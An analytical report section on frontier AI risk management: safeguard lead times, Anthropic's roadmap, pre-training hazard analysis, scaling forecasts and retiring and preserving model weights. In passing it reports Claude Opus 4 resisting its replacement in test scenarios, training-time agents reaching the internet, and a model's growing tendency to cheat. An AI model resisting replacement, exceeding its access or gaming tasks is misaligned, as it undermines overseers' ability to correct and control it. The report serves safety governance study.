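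The weakness is that the company doesn't have to state how long each safeguard will take to build. Suppose that in January 2027 a company forecasts a 10% chance of reaching the next cyberattack tier by July and a 50% chance by November. The security measures required at that tier take nine months to put in place. If work starts in February, they will be ready in November, and by its own forecast the company has a 50% chance of reaching the tier before then. To reduce that chance to 10%, it would have had to start in October 2026.

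### Anthropic's roadmap

The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets target dates for safeguards. Anthropic aims to have automated investigations of cyberattacks and central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to have made most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. These are public goals, not hard commitments. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must discuss any missed goal in its next Risk Report, but it doesn't have to delay a model.

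The results so far are mixed. Anthropic finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards more than two months early. In all 24 comparisons on its biological weapons filters, the system matched or beat the best human attack. The company postponed a project on extreme security from May to September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. In October it retired its alignment goal without replacing it, saying it needed to consider which goals were most effective.

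The timing is more worrying. The roadmap forecasts that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its main security target is set for July 2027. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had already met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That was seven weeks before the January targets and almost eight months before the July one. Publishing the dates lets outsiders notice this mismatch, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down until the safeguards are ready.

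The roadmap also covers the company's safeguards as a whole, and it doesn't identify the risks of a particular planned model or its training run.

### The argument for risk work before the final run

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should do most of their risk work before the final training run begins, while they are choosing how much computing power to use and running preliminary experiments. Strong security takes a long time to build, so work that starts after a worrying test result will probably finish too late. Staff who do the work well before release also face less commercial pressure to compromise on it.

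A company following this approach first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it will not exceed. It then works out the steps by which a model could cause harm and how likely each one is. From this it derives two thresholds, one for a measurable sign of danger and one for the strength of the safeguards. In a fictional example from the paper, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

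Each combination of risk tolerance and danger score requires a minimum strength of safeguard. Campos and colleagues say the company should pause development if it can't reach that minimum. Before the training run, the company also forecasts which danger scores the model is likely to reach, so that it can prepare the safeguards. During training, its main remaining tasks are to measure the model and search for unexpected risks.

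The Hugging Face incident strengthens this argument because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet while the model was still in training. Safeguards that were ready only after training would have come too late.

### What nobody can specify in advance

One objection to this comparison is that a general-purpose model has thousands of purposes, while a pressure vessel has only one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and which products they build around it. Methods for predicting misuse are still immature. Companies also find it hard to settle their safety objectives at the start, because these depend partly on risks that staff discover later. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not specifying its future tests and safeguards in detail.

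Campos and colleagues themselves describe a risk that early analysis could miss. A company might leave information about biological weapons out of a model's training data and conclude that the model can't help anyone make them. But if the model can process very long documents, a user could supply the missing information. Once the company discovered this, it would have to revise its analysis.

This objection is stronger against a complete list of uses than against a limit on harm. Campos and colleagues suggest, for example, a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables an attacker to damage critical infrastructure. A company can adopt such a limit without knowing what its customers will do. Ziosi and colleagues also see value in settling first principles early, so that a company doesn't have to improvise whenever the technology changes. The two papers are not from opposing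 camps, and Henry Papadatos is an author of both.

Turning the risk tolerance into a test score is harder. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given set of safeguards will keep risk below the tolerance. A company that sets a precise threshold before training may therefore be guessing.

Before a training run starts, the company knows which tools the model will have, whether its computers are connected to the internet, and who will be on call. It can therefore analyse what would happen if the model misused that access, even if it can't predict how capable the model will become.

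### How far forecasts from smaller runs help

Developers can estimate some capabilities from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Suppose a company trains three small models, each with four times the computing power of the one before. They solve 10%, 20% and 30% of a set of hacking tasks. If the trend continues, a planned model with four times the computing power of the largest will solve 40%. The company wants stronger safeguards at 50%, so it seems to have a margin of ten percentage points.

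Post-training could use up most of that margin. Anthropic's estimate for 2018 to 2024 was that post-training improvements added as much each year as a threefold increase in computing power. On the invented trend, this would raise the score by about eight points:

10 × log₄ 3 ≈ 7.9

The forecast is now 48%, and a small error could take the model past the threshold. Actual scores may not follow a straight line. Campos and colleagues cite research on scaling laws but don't test how well those laws predict dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic dropped its fixed safety margin in October 2024, it said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the margin should be.

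Small runs are also a poor guide to behaviour that develops during later training. A forecast of hacking scores would not have revealed the Hugging Face model's growing tendency to cheat.

Forecasts are still useful for deciding when to start building safeguards. If a forecast is too pessimistic, the company spends money early on safeguards it will probably need anyway. If it is too optimistic, tests during training should reveal the mistake, which is why Campos and colleagues insist on them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, whether such tests are run depends on the forecast.

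### What a decommissioning phase is for

Engineers treat decommissioning as a separate phase because removing a system can create new dangers. Automation World describes a review and an authorisation before the work starts, and a duty to keep the necessary safety functions running during the work. A training course from the automation company Emerson uses the example of a plant that operates around the clock while engineers dismantle part of a safety system during the day. They must test the system and return it to service before each evening shift. Once the dismantling is finished, they must revalidate any remaining safety function the work could have affected.

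Some hazards outlast the equipment's working life. Risktec's *The Final Frontier* describes how operators of a closed nuclear power plant first remove the fuel and other hazardous materials and store them safely on site. The plant may then need care and maintenance for many years before anyone dismantles it.

The stored weights of a withdrawn AI model are also dangerous, because a thief could run them without the filters and monitoring used when the model was on sale. Copies of open weights remain in use whatever the developer does.

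Withdrawing a model can also affect the people and systems that depend on it. Customers have to move their products to another model, which may behave differently. This becomes a safety problem if the old model was itself a safeguard. For example, a company might use an older, well-understood model to check the actions of a new one. Retiring the older model without testing its replacement in that role would leave the new model without a check known to work. The Code requires the Model Report to describe any use of a model to oversee other models, so signatories should at least know when this problem could arise.

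Later models may inherit a retired model's faults. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on data from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6. If researchers found a hidden flaw in one of those earlier models years after its retirement, OpenAI would need to know which newer models had learned from it. Other companies may also have trained models on the flawed model's outputs. The Code requires a description of each model's training data and method, which would help, but it doesn't expressly require a record of the later models derived from it.

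### How Anthropic retires models

In November 2025, Anthropic pledged in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The pledge also covers models that staff use significantly from then on, even if they are never publicly released. Anthropic can't keep every model in service because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models.

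Anthropic adopted the policy partly for safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but engaged in misaligned behaviour when it had no other option. Anthropic hopes that less drastic retirements will give models less cause to resist. The benefit is uncertain, since a promise to keep the weights can affect a model's behaviour only if the model knows about the promise and believes it.

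Anthropic also wants to let researchers study old models and to make retirements easier on users who value a particular one. Its most speculative reason is that models may have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. Staff therefore interview each model when retiring it and keep the answers with an analysis of its deployment, though Anthropic doesn't promise to act on the model's preferences. After a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the company standardised the interviews and published guidance for users who have to switch models.

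Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first model to go through its full retirement process. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model remained available to all paying users of the Claude app, and to developers on request, though Anthropic has not promised to do this for other models. A duty that ends at "retirement" could therefore end while thousands of people are still using the model. Anthropic's Risk Reports avoid this problem because they cover every publicly deployed model, whatever the company calls it.

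In November 2025, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the original commitments went a step beyond anything at other AI labs. This was his impression, not a survey of the industry. OpenAI has at least one comparable case, having deactivated and encrypted the research model from the Hugging Face incident.

### How preservation prolongs the need for security

The Code's security duty lasts until a company publishes or securely deletes a model's weights, so a company that promises never to delete them has in effect accepted a duty with no fixed end. The duty may end sooner under the Code's exemption for models weaker than an open-weight one. But the exemption refers to a model's "capabilities" in general, and an old model could be worse than an open-weight model at most tasks yet better at designing a pathogen.

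The number of stored models also grows. If a company releases four models a year and keeps each in service for 18 months, then after ten years it has six models in service and 34 in storage:

4 × 10 − 4 × 1.5 = 34

Protecting 34 stored models need not cost nearly 34 times as much as protecting one. They can share secure storage, and since nobody uses them every day, the company can encrypt them and give very few people access. The greater danger is that the company shifts its attention to newer models while old copies remain on forgotten servers.

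Anthropic's preservation commitments don't specify how it will secure the stored weights. When Anthropic made these commitments, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy still required it to delete dangerous weights it could not secure, so the two promises could have conflicted. Version 3.0 removed the deletion rule three months later, so Anthropic no longer says what it would do with weights it couldn't protect.

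The commitments also do not cover what happens if the company fails or another company buys it. The weights would then be valuable assets, and the people responsible for protecting them might be leaving. Anthropic promises to keep the weights for at least as long as the company exists, but they could still be dangerous after that.

### Which omissions are real gaps

Some of the missing duties exist under another name, usually security or reporting.

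| Missing duty | Nearest equivalent | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis for a planned model | Meta's threat modelling; the Code's forecasts and six-month plans | Partly covered, though the forecasts needn't concern a particular training run |
| Safety requirements for the training run | Security for the weights | Real gap, because protecting weights doesn't control what a model does |
| Review before withdrawing a model | The Code's description of how a company uses a model to oversee others | Real gap if a safeguard depends on the model; otherwise minor |
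| Protection of stored weights | The Code's security duty | Covered for signatories, except where the exemption applies |
| Help for dependent users | Anthropic's guidance on switching models | Mostly a commercial matter, unless the product is critical to safety |
| Tracing of derived models | Descriptions of training data in Model Reports | Real gap, although existing records could fill much of it |
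| Recall of open copies | None | No retirement duty can solve this; the decision to release has to |

The lack of safety requirements for training matters most, because harm can begin before there is a finished model to test. It would also be fairly easy to fix. Before a training run in which the model uses tools, a company could record what the model will be able to access, which alerts will stop the run, and who can overrule a decision to stop.

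A retirement review could be equally short. Before withdrawing a model, the company would check whether any safeguard relies on it, list the models derived from it, and name the person responsible for its weights. That person would need a successor, since Anthropic's promise lasts as long as the company does.
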